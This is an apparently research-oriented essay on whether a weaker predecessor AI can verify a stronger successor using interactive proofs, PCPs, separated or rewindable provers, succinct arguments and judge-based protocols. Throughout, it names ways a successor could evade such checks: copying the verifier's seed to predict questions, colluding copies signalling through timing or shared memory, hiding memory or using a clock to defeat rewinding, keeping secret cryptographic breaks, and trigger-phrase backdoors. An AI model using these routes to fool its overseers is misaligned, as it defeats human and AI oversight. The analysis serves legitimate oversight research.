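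Even statistical soundness depends on what the prover knows about the random numbers. In the wallet test, the coin tosses have to stay secret. In sum-check, the verifier can announce each number as soon as she draws it, provided the prover could not have predicted it before sending its line. Suppose the prover that claims a count of 4 knows in advance that the first number will be 5. It can send 57x₁ + 24. The values at 0 and 1 are 24 and 81, which add up to 105, or 4 modulo 101, so the line passes the first check. At 5 it gives 309, or 6 modulo 101, the same value as the true line. The prover can then answer honestly for the rest of the conversation, and the verifier will accept the false count.

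Keeping its questions unpredictable is a practical problem for an AI verifier. Carlson lists a suitable pseudo-random number generator among the conditions for using interactive proofs on AI systems. Such a generator computes its whole output from a short starting value, the seed. A prover of unlimited power could work out the seed from the first few numbers and predict the rest, so the proof would have only computational soundness, meaning it would be reliable only against provers with limited computing power. A successor might not need to work out the seed. If it could copy its predecessor's program and seed, it could run the copy ahead and read the questions. The predecessor would need a physical source of randomness that the successor can neither read in advance nor influence.

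### The claim has to be an exact formula

Thaler points out that the verifier can run nearly all of sum-check without knowing which polynomial is being summed. The verifier's questions are random numbers, and she needs only a limit on the powers of the variables in advance. She uses the polynomial itself only at the end, when she evaluates it at one point. If the prover could influence that value, it could get any count accepted.

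The verifier therefore needs the exact formula, and it has to be short enough for her to evaluate. A formula about a successor would have to include the successor's program and a definition of misbehaviour. The usual translation of a program into a formula adds a variable for each intermediate result, so the formula for a large AI system would be enormous. A verifier with less memory than her successor might have trouble even reading it.

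The requirement to define misbehaviour is harder to meet. Carlson's conditions include finding a representation of the property to be proved, and the soundness of sum-check does not help with that. A predecessor that can only recognise bad behaviour when it sees it has no formula to evaluate. It can judge only real cases, so it cannot give a value for x₁ = 5, which corresponds to no real case.

### What an honest prover has to pay

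The verifier's work in sum-check grows roughly in proportion to the length of the formula, but the prover's work grows exponentially with the number of variables. To send the first polynomial for a formula with n variables, the prover has to add up values over 2ⁿ⁻¹ settings of the remaining variables. Each later round takes about half as much work as the one before, so the total is roughly 2ⁿ evaluations, multiplied by a factor that depends on the highest powers of the variables in the polynomial. Thaler remarks that a prover that needs exponential time will not be able to handle inputs of even moderate size.

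An honest prover has to do all of this work to succeed, although a dishonest one can skip it and will almost certainly fail. Suppose the predecessor can evaluate its formula 2⁶⁰ times in the time available, and the successor is about a million times faster, so it can manage 2⁸⁰ evaluations. With 60 variables or fewer, the predecessor can count the satisfying assignments itself. With more than about 80, the successor cannot complete the proof. The successor's extra speed therefore helps only with formulas in a range of about 20 variables. For inputs of 300 bits, the successor would have to be 2²⁴⁰ times as fast as its predecessor.

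These figures assume that the prover goes through every setting, but the structure of some formulas allows shortcuts. In the small example, x₃ appears only in the factor 1 − x₃, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, so the prover can ignore x₃ until the last round. A more skilful successor might find shortcuts that its predecessor would miss. But these shortcuts would have to work for the polynomial at points such as x₁ = 5, and most methods for reasoning about logical formulas deal only with true and false.

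For the same reason, a successor could know that a claim is true and still be unable to prove it in this way. Suppose it has found a clever argument that no bad input exists. Sum-check requires it to compute long sums over a field, and the argument may not help with that. To show that a formula has no satisfying assignments, the honest prover has to be able to count satisfying assignments in general, which is apparently a harder problem. Babai listed whether a weaker prover would be enough as an open question in 1990, and Arora and Barak still did so in 2007. The successor could write out its argument step by step and send that, but the predecessor would then be checking an ordinary certificate and would not need to ask questions.

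Interactive proofs are more practical when the prover only has to do what it already claims to be able to do. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan used this to check a program's answers one at a time, with the program itself as the prover. If a program for comparing networks reports that two of them differ, the checker can give it scrambled copies and see whether it can tell which network each copy came from. A wrong answer will very probably fail this test. But passing it supports only that one answer, and Arora and Barak stress that the program may still be wrong on other inputs. A predecessor could use such checks on some of its successor's outputs.

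Sum-check requires so much computation from the honest prover that premise 4 fails for most universal claims of a useful size about the successor itself. Later protocols reduce the honest prover's work to close to that of running the computation being verified, but someone must still be able to run that computation.

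## Spot checks, several provers and delegated computation

Suppose a successor tests itself on 2⁴⁰ inputs, about a trillion, and gives its predecessor a complete record of the results. The predecessor has time to read only a few thousand entries. If the successor has falsified just one entry, a random sample will almost certainly miss it. But the predecessor can require the record in a different form, in which any falsehood affects a large share of the entries, so reading a few bits will probably expose it.

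### Proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few bits

According to the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, such a form exists for every question in NP. Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra, and then Arora with four other colleagues, proved it in 1992. A prover that has an ordinary certificate can rewrite it as a longer proof, whose length is at most a fixed power of the original length. The verifier picks a few positions at random and reads only the bits there. She always accepts an honest prover's proof of a true claim. If the claim is false, she rejects with probability at least one half, whatever the prover has written. She reads the same number of bits per check whether the proof has a thousand bits or a trillion, and twenty independent checks bring her chance of accepting a false claim below one in a million. Johan Håstad later showed that three bits per check are enough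 if she can tolerate occasionally rejecting a correct proof, with the chance of accepting a false claim just over one half per check.

A simple but wasteful way of rewriting a certificate shows how errors spread. For the three-bit certificate 101, the prover adds up the bits in every selection of positions, modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0), and writes down all the sums. The table compares them with the sums for 111.

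| Positions added | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Certificate 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The certificates differ only in the second bit, but that bit contributes to four of the eight sums, so all four change. Two longer certificates that differ at all, even in one bit out of a million, also differ in exactly half of their sums.

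Suppose the prover claims that there are three bits, each different from the other two, which is impossible because a bit has only two values. As sums, the conditions are x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₂ + x₃ = 1 and x₁ + x₃ = 1, and the certificate 101 breaks only the last. The verifier adds up a random selection of the conditions. If she picks x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ + x₃ = 1, the two x₁s cancel and she gets x₂ + x₃ = 0. The prover's entry for positions 2 and 3 is 1, so she rejects. Half of all selections include the broken condition, and each of those produces a mismatch. The proportion would still be half with a million conditions, even if the certificate broke only one.

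A dishonest prover might write entries that are not the sums of any certificate. The verifier can test for this by adding the entries for two random selections and comparing the result with the entry for the positions in exactly one of them. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced this test around 1990. A list that differs from every genuine list in at least a tenth of its entries fails the test at least a tenth of the time. The verifier also works out each entry she needs from two random ones, so the prover gains nothing by falsifying only the entries she needs.

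She could check conditions this simple without any prover. Hard problems need conditions that multiply bits together, and the proof then needs a second list with sums of products. Each extra bit doubles the length of the list, so a 300-bit certificate would need 2³⁰⁰ entries. The full theorem avoids this exponential growth by using polynomials, as sum-check does. A prover can treat 1,000 numbers as values of a polynomial whose highest power is at most 999, and write out its values at a million points. Changing any of the numbers produces a different polynomial, which matches the original at no more than 999 points, so over 99.9% of the list changes.

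Spot checks require the prover to commit to the whole proof before it learns which positions the verifier will read. A successor that supplied bits on request could make up each one to fit the question. The predecessor therefore needs the proof stored where the successor can no longer change it.

In 1991, a year before the PCP theorem, László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy proposed in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* that such proofs could let one reliable PC monitor many supercomputers running powerful but untrusted software. The PC's position is close to the predecessor's. The supercomputers write out their work in a checkable form, and the PC's computing time then grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40. Only the checker has to be trustworthy, and it is small enough to build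 into hardware and examine thoroughly. The input and output must be in an error-correcting code, a redundant form like the lists above, because a checker that reads so little would otherwise miss a small change in the task. The method also works for formal mathematical proofs.

A predecessor could use this to confirm that its successor ran all trillion tests and passed every one. That would establish that a claim holds for every input in a set, but only if the set is small enough for the successor to test in full. A trillion tests are roughly enough to cover every 40-bit input, which is five characters of text. The PC also confirms only that the supercomputers ran a given program correctly, so a program with a harmful purpose would pass.

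### Provers that cannot talk to each other

A verifier can question two provers separately, as detectives do with suspects, instead of checking a written proof fixed in advance. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson proposed this in 1988. Two years later, Babai, Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that such a verifier can check exactly the problems in NEXP, a result written MIP = NEXP. These are the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. NEXP is provably larger than NP and contains all of PSPACE, the limit for a single prover.

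Using two provers that cannot communicate solves the problem of invented answers. Suppose the verifier wants the bits at three positions of a proof that is too long to send. A single prover could choose each bit based on the other two positions. So she asks one prover for all three bits and the other for just one of them, picked at random. The second prover does not know the other two positions, so its answer cannot depend on them. If the first prover adjusts its answers to the combination of questions, the two will sometimes disagree, and the verifier will reject. To be sure of agreeing, both must answer from the same fixed proof, which the verifier can then check as if it were written down.

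In practice the two provers would probably be copies of one model, since a developer can easily make a second copy of a successor. The theorem's soundness holds even if the provers have agreed beforehand on their answers to every possible question, and identical weights are one form of such an agreement. If the copies tell the same lie, it still has to be one fixed proof of a false claim, which the verifier's checks will probably expose.

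The theorem assumes that the copies cannot communicate once questioning has begun. They must not share a memory file or a network connection, or be able to signal to each other through the timing of their replies or their use of a common processor. A weak verifier has to rule out these channels even though the copies may know more about computers than she does, so her confidence depends on the isolation as well as the mathematics. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that uses a single model and restores it to a saved state between questions.

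Like sum-check, the protocol requires a lot of computation from honest provers. For a claim about 2³⁰⁰ inputs, they may have to compute values from a proof with at least that many entries, and separating the provers doesn't reduce this work.

### Delegating a computation

The work becomes manageable when the claim is about a computation the prover can run. In delegated computation, a weak party gives a stronger one a program and an input, and wants to be sure the output is correct.

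Rūsiņš Freivalds published an early example in 1977. A prover is given two 1,000 by 1,000 tables of numbers, or matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that it claims is their product. Computing C by the school method takes a billion multiplications, 1,000 for each of its million entries. To check C, the verifier picks a random column r of 1,000 zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and also multiplies C by r. If C is correct, the two final columns are identical.

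If even one entry of C is wrong, the two vectors differ with probability at least one half. The wrong entry is multiplied by only one digit of r. Switching that digit between 0 and 1 changes the discrepancy in the entry's row, so at most one of the two settings can make that discrepancy zero.

Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes 3 million multiplications of numbers. Twenty rounds take 60 million, about a seventeenth of the work of computing the product, and the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most 2⁻²⁰, just under one in a million. If the arithmetic is in a field with more than a million elements, the verifier can draw r from the whole field and get the same assurance in one round of 3 million, and in either case the honest prover does no extra work.

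A much faster way of multiplying matrices would make the comparison less impressive. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply n by n matrices grows roughly as n to the power 9/4, according to a Scientific American report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. The number of steps in Freivalds' check grows as n², so for large enough matrices, checking a product takes less work than computing it by any method. This is a rare case in which a theorem, and not just experience, supports premise 1. However, the proven gap grows only as the fourth root of n, which is less than 6 for n = 1000, and the algorithms that come close to the limit are impractical.

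Most programs have no check as simple as this. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol for a much wider range of computations in *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles*. They write the computation as a circuit of S gates arranged in D layers, where each gate adds or multiplies two values. As in sum-check, a polynomial represents the values in each layer.

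The prover announces the output, and the verifier turns it into a claim about the top layer's polynomial at a random point. Each gate takes its values from the layer below, so this claim is equivalent to one about a sum over pairs of gates in that layer. Sum-check reduces it to a claim about the lower layer's polynomial at another random point. The two parties repeat this layer by layer until they reach the input, where the verifier can compute the value herself. If the prover lied about the output, it will almost certainly have to defend a false claim at every layer, and the verifier will detect the lie when she checks the last claim against the input.

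In the original protocol, the honest prover's running time is polynomial in S. Later versions reduce it to roughly S. The verifier's running time is about (n + D) times a power of log S, where n is the length of the input. For a circuit with 100 layers of ten billion gates each, a trillion in total, the verifier has to read the input and carry out about 6,800 rounds of sum-check, with a few arithmetic operations in each. Theorists call such protocols doubly efficient because both the prover and the verifier finish in reasonable time.

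The circuit's structure must be regular enough for the verifier to work out its wiring from a short description. Otherwise she has to read the whole circuit once in advance, which is worthwhile if she will use it for many inputs. Depth is a more serious limitation. If a trillion steps each depend on the step before, the circuit has a trillion layers, and the verifier saves no work. Within these limits, the protocol has statistical soundness and the honest prover needs only a feasible amount of computation, so premises 2 and 4 both hold.

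### Short arguments with no conversation

Joe Kilian avoided the depth limitation in 1992 by combining the PCP theorem with cryptography. His protocol uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, such as 32 bytes. Two different pieces of data can have the same fingerprint, but with a good hash function nobody knows a feasible way to find such a pair.

The prover writes out a probabilistically checkable proof. It computes a fingerprint of each entry, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one remains, and sends only that last one to the verifier. The verifier then chooses positions to read, and for each one the prover sends the entry and the neighbouring fingerprints on the path to the top. The verifier uses these to recompute the final fingerprint and compares it with the one sent earlier. For a proof with a billion entries, that is about 30 fingerprints,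 or just under a kilobyte, per position. To change an entry after learning which positions will be read, the prover would need two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

In 1994, Silvio Micali removed the need for back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier. The prover computes the positions to be checked by applying a hash function to the final fingerprint, so it cannot choose them directly. It can then send everything in one message, which anyone can check later. Theorists call such messages succinct non-interactive arguments, where "argument" means a proof that is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that such systems are already widely used.

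Without a conversation, a dishonest prover can retry in private. If each attempt has a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of producing convenient positions, a prover that can make a trillion attempts will probably succeed, and the verifier will see only the successful one. Designers therefore aim for a chance of about 2⁻¹²⁸ per attempt. A prover that also influences the program being checked may be able to cheat without relying on luck. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that, for one standard construction based on the Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum protocol, an attacker can design a circuit and then prove a false output for it. The attack works with any choice of hash function, because the malicious circuit can compute that function itself. This would be a concern for a predecessor whose successor had helped to write the program.

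Mistakes in the proof system can be just as damaging. In 2018 a cryptographer working on the digital currency Zcash found an error in its published proof system that would have let anyone who knew of it create counterfeit money. The error had gone unnoticed for about four years.

### Proving what a neural network computed

Running a trained network is mostly matrix multiplication, so a prover can use these methods to show that a given network produced a given output. The owner publishes a fingerprint of the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and attaches a proof to each answer. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the network.

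The computation needed for a proof has fallen quickly but is still large. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system zkLLM could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 zkGPT needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model about a hundredth of that size. zkPyTorch, also from 2025, took about 150 seconds on one processor core for each token, or word fragment, that the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 produced. At that rate, a thousand-word answer of some 1,300 tokens would take more than two days. If the computation grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would need about five hours per token on one core. More processors would shorten the wait without reducing the total work. Cryptography accounts for part of that work. In a 2026 test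 on a different computation, Guan and colleagues found that a prover that didn't need cryptography ran about twice as fast.

These proofs are also about a slightly altered network. Neural networks normally calculate with rounded decimals, but the proof systems use exact arithmetic in a field, so the prover must first convert the weights and operations.

If the proof passes, it establishes that these weights gave this answer to this input. That is useful if the predecessor has already examined one set of weights and someone may have substituted another. But the proof can pass whether the answer is helpful or harmful. If the successor's weights make it misbehave when it is given a secret phrase, an honest prover can correctly prove that the weights produced the misbehaviour. A proof about one input also doesn't show how the successor will respond to any other. Other protocols can prove that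 a training run followed a stated recipe, but, as Salib's paper-clip makers illustrate, a recipe that rewards the right thing can still produce a system with a different goal.

A proof can instead show that the answer is correct, whatever network produced it. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum have trained "self-proving models", which give an answer together with a proof that it is correct. One task was to find the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53. It divides both, and since 212 − 159 = 53, any number that divides both must also divide 53, so no common divisor is larger. A verifier can confirm this without knowing anything about the model. The approach needs a definition of a correct answer, and there isn't one yet for goals.

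### When the prover is the better mathematician

Computational soundness protects the predecessor only if its successor cannot solve certain problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible, such as finding two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. Nobody has proved that any of them is infeasible, and such a proof would also settle P versus NP.

The evidence for the assumption is that many capable people have tried and failed to solve the problems. This is good evidence about provers no better at mathematics than those people, but much weaker evidence about a successor that is better than everyone who has tried, including its predecessor. If the successor found a method, it could keep the method secret, and the predecessor would go on accepting its proofs. Guan and colleagues raise this concern about using succinct arguments to oversee AI, because AI systems have begun to undermine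 such assumptions. Several results from the autumn of 2026 help show how far this has gone.

**Elliptic curves.** Many compact proof systems, and most digital signatures on the internet, use points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add a point to itself k times, but recovering k from the result, the discrete logarithm problem, seems to be very hard. For P-256, a widely used curve, the best general method takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. In late October researchers in Bochum published a faster algorithm for very large curves that builds on the AI-found refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, gives its running time for b-bit numbers as 2^(c·b/(log b)^¼), where c is a constant.

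This does not break P-256. With the constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives about 2¹⁵² operations, more than the old method needs. Satoru Kanno's *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* (2026) asks whether ECDSA, the standard signature scheme, has really been broken. It examines a later version of the algorithm, from Zhejiang University, that needs no random choices. Kanno calculated that for P-256 a single step of this version already requires far more work than the old method, so the estimate of 2¹²⁸ stands. He does not rule out a faster way to do that step.

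**Lattices.** A large quantum computer would break existing elliptic-curve systems, so the US standards institute NIST has adopted replacements. Most are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for a family of lattice problems closely related to those standards. A group of cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The algorithm exploits the algebraic structure that makes the standard schemes efficient. For lattices of a fixed rank, its running time is only slightly worse than polynomial. It is n to the power of a constant times log n, where n measures the size of each structured component.

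The standards use small values of n, between 256 and 1,024 (Ryan 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*), while the attack is useful only at extremely large sizes. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest standard versions. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and none on lattices without the special structure. Other results in the same collection strengthen the case for relying on lattices without that structure. Still, CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and advises adding standards based on other kinds of mathematics.

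**Unpublished weaknesses.** On 28 November, Basu and Sabin reported that AI had not publicly shown that it could break widely used encryption. A week later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. Even so, both companies plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

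The companies had made these discoveries over several months. During that time, the companies with the strongest models knew that the assumptions behind the affected systems had failed, but other users of those systems had no way of knowing. A predecessor that relies on computational soundness would be in the same position as those users, and its successor would be in the position of the companies.

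**A curve behind many succinct proofs.** On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by privacy services. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets are safe. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026) says the weakness is in BN254, an elliptic curve on which many succinct arguments depend. This is the result that bears most directly on soundness. Users of one such service, Tornado Cash, deposit money and later withdraw it by proving that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. The foundation advised them to take their money out. Someone who could produce false proofs that the checking software accepts could presumably withdraw other people's deposits.

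None of the published algorithms attacks hash functions, so arguments in the style of Kilian and Micali remain safer than those built on curves. But they still require the predecessor to guess what its successor cannot do. The Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum protocol, in its original interactive form, and methods that use separated provers don't require this guess. With these, the predecessor has to do more checking and keep its questions unpredictable or its provers apart. It can at least inspect these physical conditions, but not the mathematics that its successor has kept to itself.

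## Claims that rest on a judge's opinion

Premise 3 requires a version of "the successor has the right goals" that proof systems can handle. The protocols described so far start from a formula or a program, but people often decide whether conduct is good by asking a judge. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a language model drafts a long legal contract, which is correct if a human expert would accept every passage. Nobody has a formula for what the expert would accept. Assessing a successor would probably also depend on a judge, either a human or the predecessor itself, though a program might choose which of the successor's replies to examine and combine the judge's verdicts.

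Theorists model such a judge as an oracle, which everyone can query but nobody can inspect, and which always gives the same answer to the same question. A result about proofs relativises if it still holds when the prover and verifier can both query the same oracle, whatever its answers. Shamir's theorem that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof does not relativise, and neither does MIP = NEXP, the corresponding theorem for multiple provers who cannot communicate with each other.

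### A question the judge cannot answer

In sum-check, the verifier uses the formula only in the last step, when she evaluates it at random numbers she has drawn. Aaronson and Wigderson's *Algebrization* traces the problem to this step, because if the formula includes a judge's verdicts, she needs to know the judge's answer for inputs other than 0 and 1.

Suppose two bits describe a situation. The first, x₁, is 1 if the user is a child and 0 if the user is an adult. The second, x₂, is 1 if the successor explains how to pick a lock and 0 if it doesn't. J(x₁, x₂) is 1 if the judge objects and 0 otherwise. The prover claims that the judge objects to exactly one of the four situations. The arithmetic is modulo 101, and the verifier draws 5 and 10, so at the end she needs J(5, 10). The judge can't find this value by assessing a situation, because x₁ and x₂ are always 0 or 1 in a real one.

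If the judge improvised an answer, it would be useless, because it has to fit the polynomial that passes through the judge's four real answers. The value of that polynomial at (5, 10) is

36·J(0, 0) + 61·J(0, 1) + 56·J(1, 0) + 50·J(1, 1), modulo 101.

The result depends on every real answer, so the verifier has to ask all four real questions. For situations described by 300 bits, she would have to ask 2³⁰⁰ questions, which the protocol was meant to avoid.

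Aaronson and Wigderson show that interactive proofs work again if the verifier can question an extended oracle, one that also gives the polynomial's values at other field elements. But such an oracle would provide far more information than any judge could. They credit Juma, Kabanets, Rackoff and Shpilka with observing that, for the simplest extension, a single question can give the average of all the real answers. The verifier sets every input to ½ (which is 51 modulo 101, since 2 × 51 = 102). In the example, the result is a quarter of the number of objections. With 300 bits and a large enough field, one such answer would reveal whether the judge objects to any of the 2³⁰⁰ situations.

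### Why no protocol works for every judge

There are limits to what any protocol can do, even if it avoids these meaningless questions. Hartmanis, Håstad and colleagues (1992) proved that if coin tosses decide an oracle's answers, then with probability 1, interactive proofs with access to that oracle don't even cover coNP, the class that contains universal claims. The result also holds for several separated provers.

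Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has drawn from results like this the rule that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The team calls the rule a heuristic and has not defined exactly which results it excludes. The team would welcome exceptions, because methods that do not relativise are often more powerful. The rule is meant for verifiers that resemble humans, and other methods may suit stronger verifiers. A result that relativises may still be no use, because a shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the machine's.

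*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) studies the random oracle model (ROM), in which an oracle gives random answers to questions. It proves that some computations with t steps have no reliable verifier that asks the oracle far fewer than t questions. This holds even if the verifier can exchange messages with the prover and only has to catch cheating provers with limited computing power (computational soundness).

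A simplified case shows how the proof works. A judge answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random, as if by tossing a coin, and a prover falsely claims that the number of yes answers is even. The dishonest prover picks one question at random, pretends that the judge gave the opposite answer, and otherwise does exactly what an honest prover would do. The verifier therefore receives the same messages that an honest prover would have sent if the judge had given that answer. She can detect the lie only by asking the judge that question. If she asks ten of the 1,000, her chance of doing so is 1%, so a verifier who accepts true claims will accept this false one about 99% of the time. The dishonest prover needs hardly more computing power than an honest one, so cryptography cannot stop it.

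The proof relies on a judge whose answers are unrelated to one another. Real judges are more predictable, since someone who objects to a lie in one conversation will probably object to a similar lie in the next. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient protocol that works for every judge and every computation, but one could still work under extra assumptions. One option is to add a second prover that argues against the first, as in debate. Chen and colleagues instead make an assumption about the computation.

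### Spot checks on robust computations

In the example with 1,000 questions, a single false answer reverses the result. Chen and colleagues instead consider computations that they call ε-robust, meaning that the output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Suppose a judge rates a million of a successor's replies, and the successor passes if at least 95% are acceptable. If only 94% are acceptable, a dishonest prover has to falsify the verdicts on 10,000 replies, or 1% of them, for the successor to pass. If 94.9999% are acceptable, falsifying one verdict is enough. How well the test resists a dishonest prover therefore depends on how far the true share is from the threshold, as well as on the rule.

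In Chen and colleagues' simplest protocol, the prover runs the whole computation and records every question it asks the judge, along with the answer. It sends the verifier a fingerprint of the record, as in Kilian's protocol, so that it cannot change the record later. It then proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. This proof doesn't involve the judge, because the answers are now ordinary data. Finally, the verifier picks entries at random, asks the judge the same questions and compares the answers.

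If a claim can be false only when more than 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, each random check of a false claim has a probability below 0.99 of missing the wrong answers. The chance that 690 checks all miss is below 0.99⁶⁹⁰, which is just under one in a thousand. The number of checks needed is the same whether the record has a million entries or a trillion. More checks are needed as the margin shrinks, about 6,900 if one wrong answer in a thousand could change the output.

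Later questions may depend on earlier answers. For example, a judge who finds a reply suspicious might get different follow-up questions. The definition of robustness allows for this by counting only the answers that the prover falsifies, not the changes that follow from them. A computation is therefore not robust if one early verdict decides everything afterwards, however many questions follow.

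Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle represents human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that a few mistakes could reverse would not mean much. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority view of several people. This should help with careless mistakes, but not with a misconception that all the judges share.

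### Rewinding the prover

The protocol just described has only computational soundness because it relies on a hash function. Chen and colleagues also have a version with statistical soundness, but it requires much more work from the verifier. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues found a way to get statistical soundness with little work for the verifier by using the fact that the prover is a program.

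Their method is a rewindable proof. The prover works out a long proof and keeps it in memory, and the verifier saves a copy of the prover's complete state. She asks for the entry at one position, restores the saved state, asks for another entry, and so on. Each restoration erases all trace of her earlier questions from the prover, so, like separated provers, it has to answer from one fixed proof.

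Restoring the state therefore replaces the hash function and leaves the prover no code to break. A dishonest prover also gets only one attempt, which the verifier observes, so Guan and colleagues could aim for an error of about 2⁻⁴⁰ instead of the 2⁻¹²⁸ usual for non-interactive proofs.

Soundness fails if the prover has any memory that the verifier does not restore. A prover that could write to a file elsewhere might record each question and read the list after every restoration. A prover with access to a clock could presumably work out how often the verifier had rewound it. The predecessor therefore needs full control of the machine that runs the successor. It may have that control before it releases the successor, but probably not afterwards. Copying a large model's state also takes time, which Guan and colleagues leave out of their calculations.

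They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that guessed the digit from only six pixels of an image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. The computation ran the judge on many such selections from one image and accepted a proposed digit if more than half of the guesses matched it.

| Selections of pixels judged | Questions the verifier asked (median) | Verifier's time, compared with running the computation |
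|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| 1,048,576 | 76 | 3.97 times as long |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

The number of questions the verifier asked hardly changed with size, because robustness stayed about the same. At every size, about 30% of the judge's answers typically had to be wrong for a false claim to pass. From about seven million selections upwards, checking the proof was also faster than running the computation. This understates the saving, because looking up the judge's answers in a table took almost no time. With a slow judge, the number of questions would matter most. At the larger sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as the plain computation.

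The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but provides little evidence about which useful claims are robust. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the majority was fairly clear. They also point out that the verifier did not really need a prover here, because she could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many selections herself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.

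### Misbehaviour in one rare situation

Suppose a predecessor is checking whether its successor ever does anything seriously wrong. It has records of the successor's behaviour in a trillion situations, and the claim is that the judge approves of every record. In one record the successor disables its off switch, and the judge would object. To make the claim look true, the prover has to misreport only that verdict. If the predecessor puts 690 randomly chosen records to the judge, the chance that they include this one is less than one in a billion. To find it with 99.9% probability, the predecessor would have to put 99.9% of the records to the judge.

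Such a claim is about as far from robust as possible, so neither the guarantee from Chen and colleagues nor the one from Guan and colleagues covers it. Having the judge rate every record five times and taking the majority verdict doesn't change this. The prover then has to falsify three verdicts instead of one, but the total number of verdicts rises to five trillion, so the false share is slightly smaller than before.

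Sum-check catches a single bad input because it works with a polynomial that encodes the inputs, and changing one input changes the polynomial's value at almost every point. A judge's verdict on one situation has no such effect on the verdicts about others. To get that effect, the verifier would need answers at points that don't correspond to any situation.

The predecessor could weaken the claim to "the judge approves of at least 99% of the records". That version can be robust, but a successor that misbehaves once in a trillion situations would easily satisfy it. The predecessor could also estimate the percentage from its own sample, as in the MNIST experiment.

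Whether this weaker assurance is enough depends on the successor's work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe, and one of its four main claims is that the setting tolerates some errors. Sorting documents under supervision might meet that condition, but controlling the successor's own off switch does not, because a single error could be irreversible.

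*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes another way to catch a single false verdict. It assumes that the judge digitally signs each answer. The prover collects the signed answers and gives a short proof that all the signatures are valid and that the answers lead to the claimed output. The prover would have to forge a signature to falsify even one verdict, so the computation no longer needs to be robust.

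The judge has to answer every question, though. A human who spent one minute on each record would need about two million years to judge a trillion. An AI judge could work much faster, and Chiesa and colleagues suggest running a digital oracle on trusted hardware that signs its answers. The predecessor must then trust whoever holds the signing key and rely on cryptography that its successor might break. The signatures also cover only situations the judge has seen, and it could never see every possible one.

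### When the judge is an AI

The oracle model suits human judges because nobody can write down a human's judgement as a circuit. But if the judge is the predecessor, and the predecessor is a neural network, it reaches its verdict on a record by a long but definite calculation with known weights. A prover can turn that calculation into polynomials, so no part of it is a black box.

Chen and colleagues have a protocol that needs only one question to the oracle when the oracle is itself a polynomial of low degree, meaning its highest power is modest. The prover encodes all the questions in one polynomial, G, and all the answers in another, F. If every answer is correct, F(u) equals the oracle's answer to G(u) for every number u in the field. If even one is false, the two values match at only a small share of points. The verifier picks u at random and asks the oracle about G(u), which will usually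 be meaningless to a human. Even if only one answer in a trillion is false, this question will almost certainly expose it. The protocol uses cryptography to fix the two polynomials, so its soundness is only computational.

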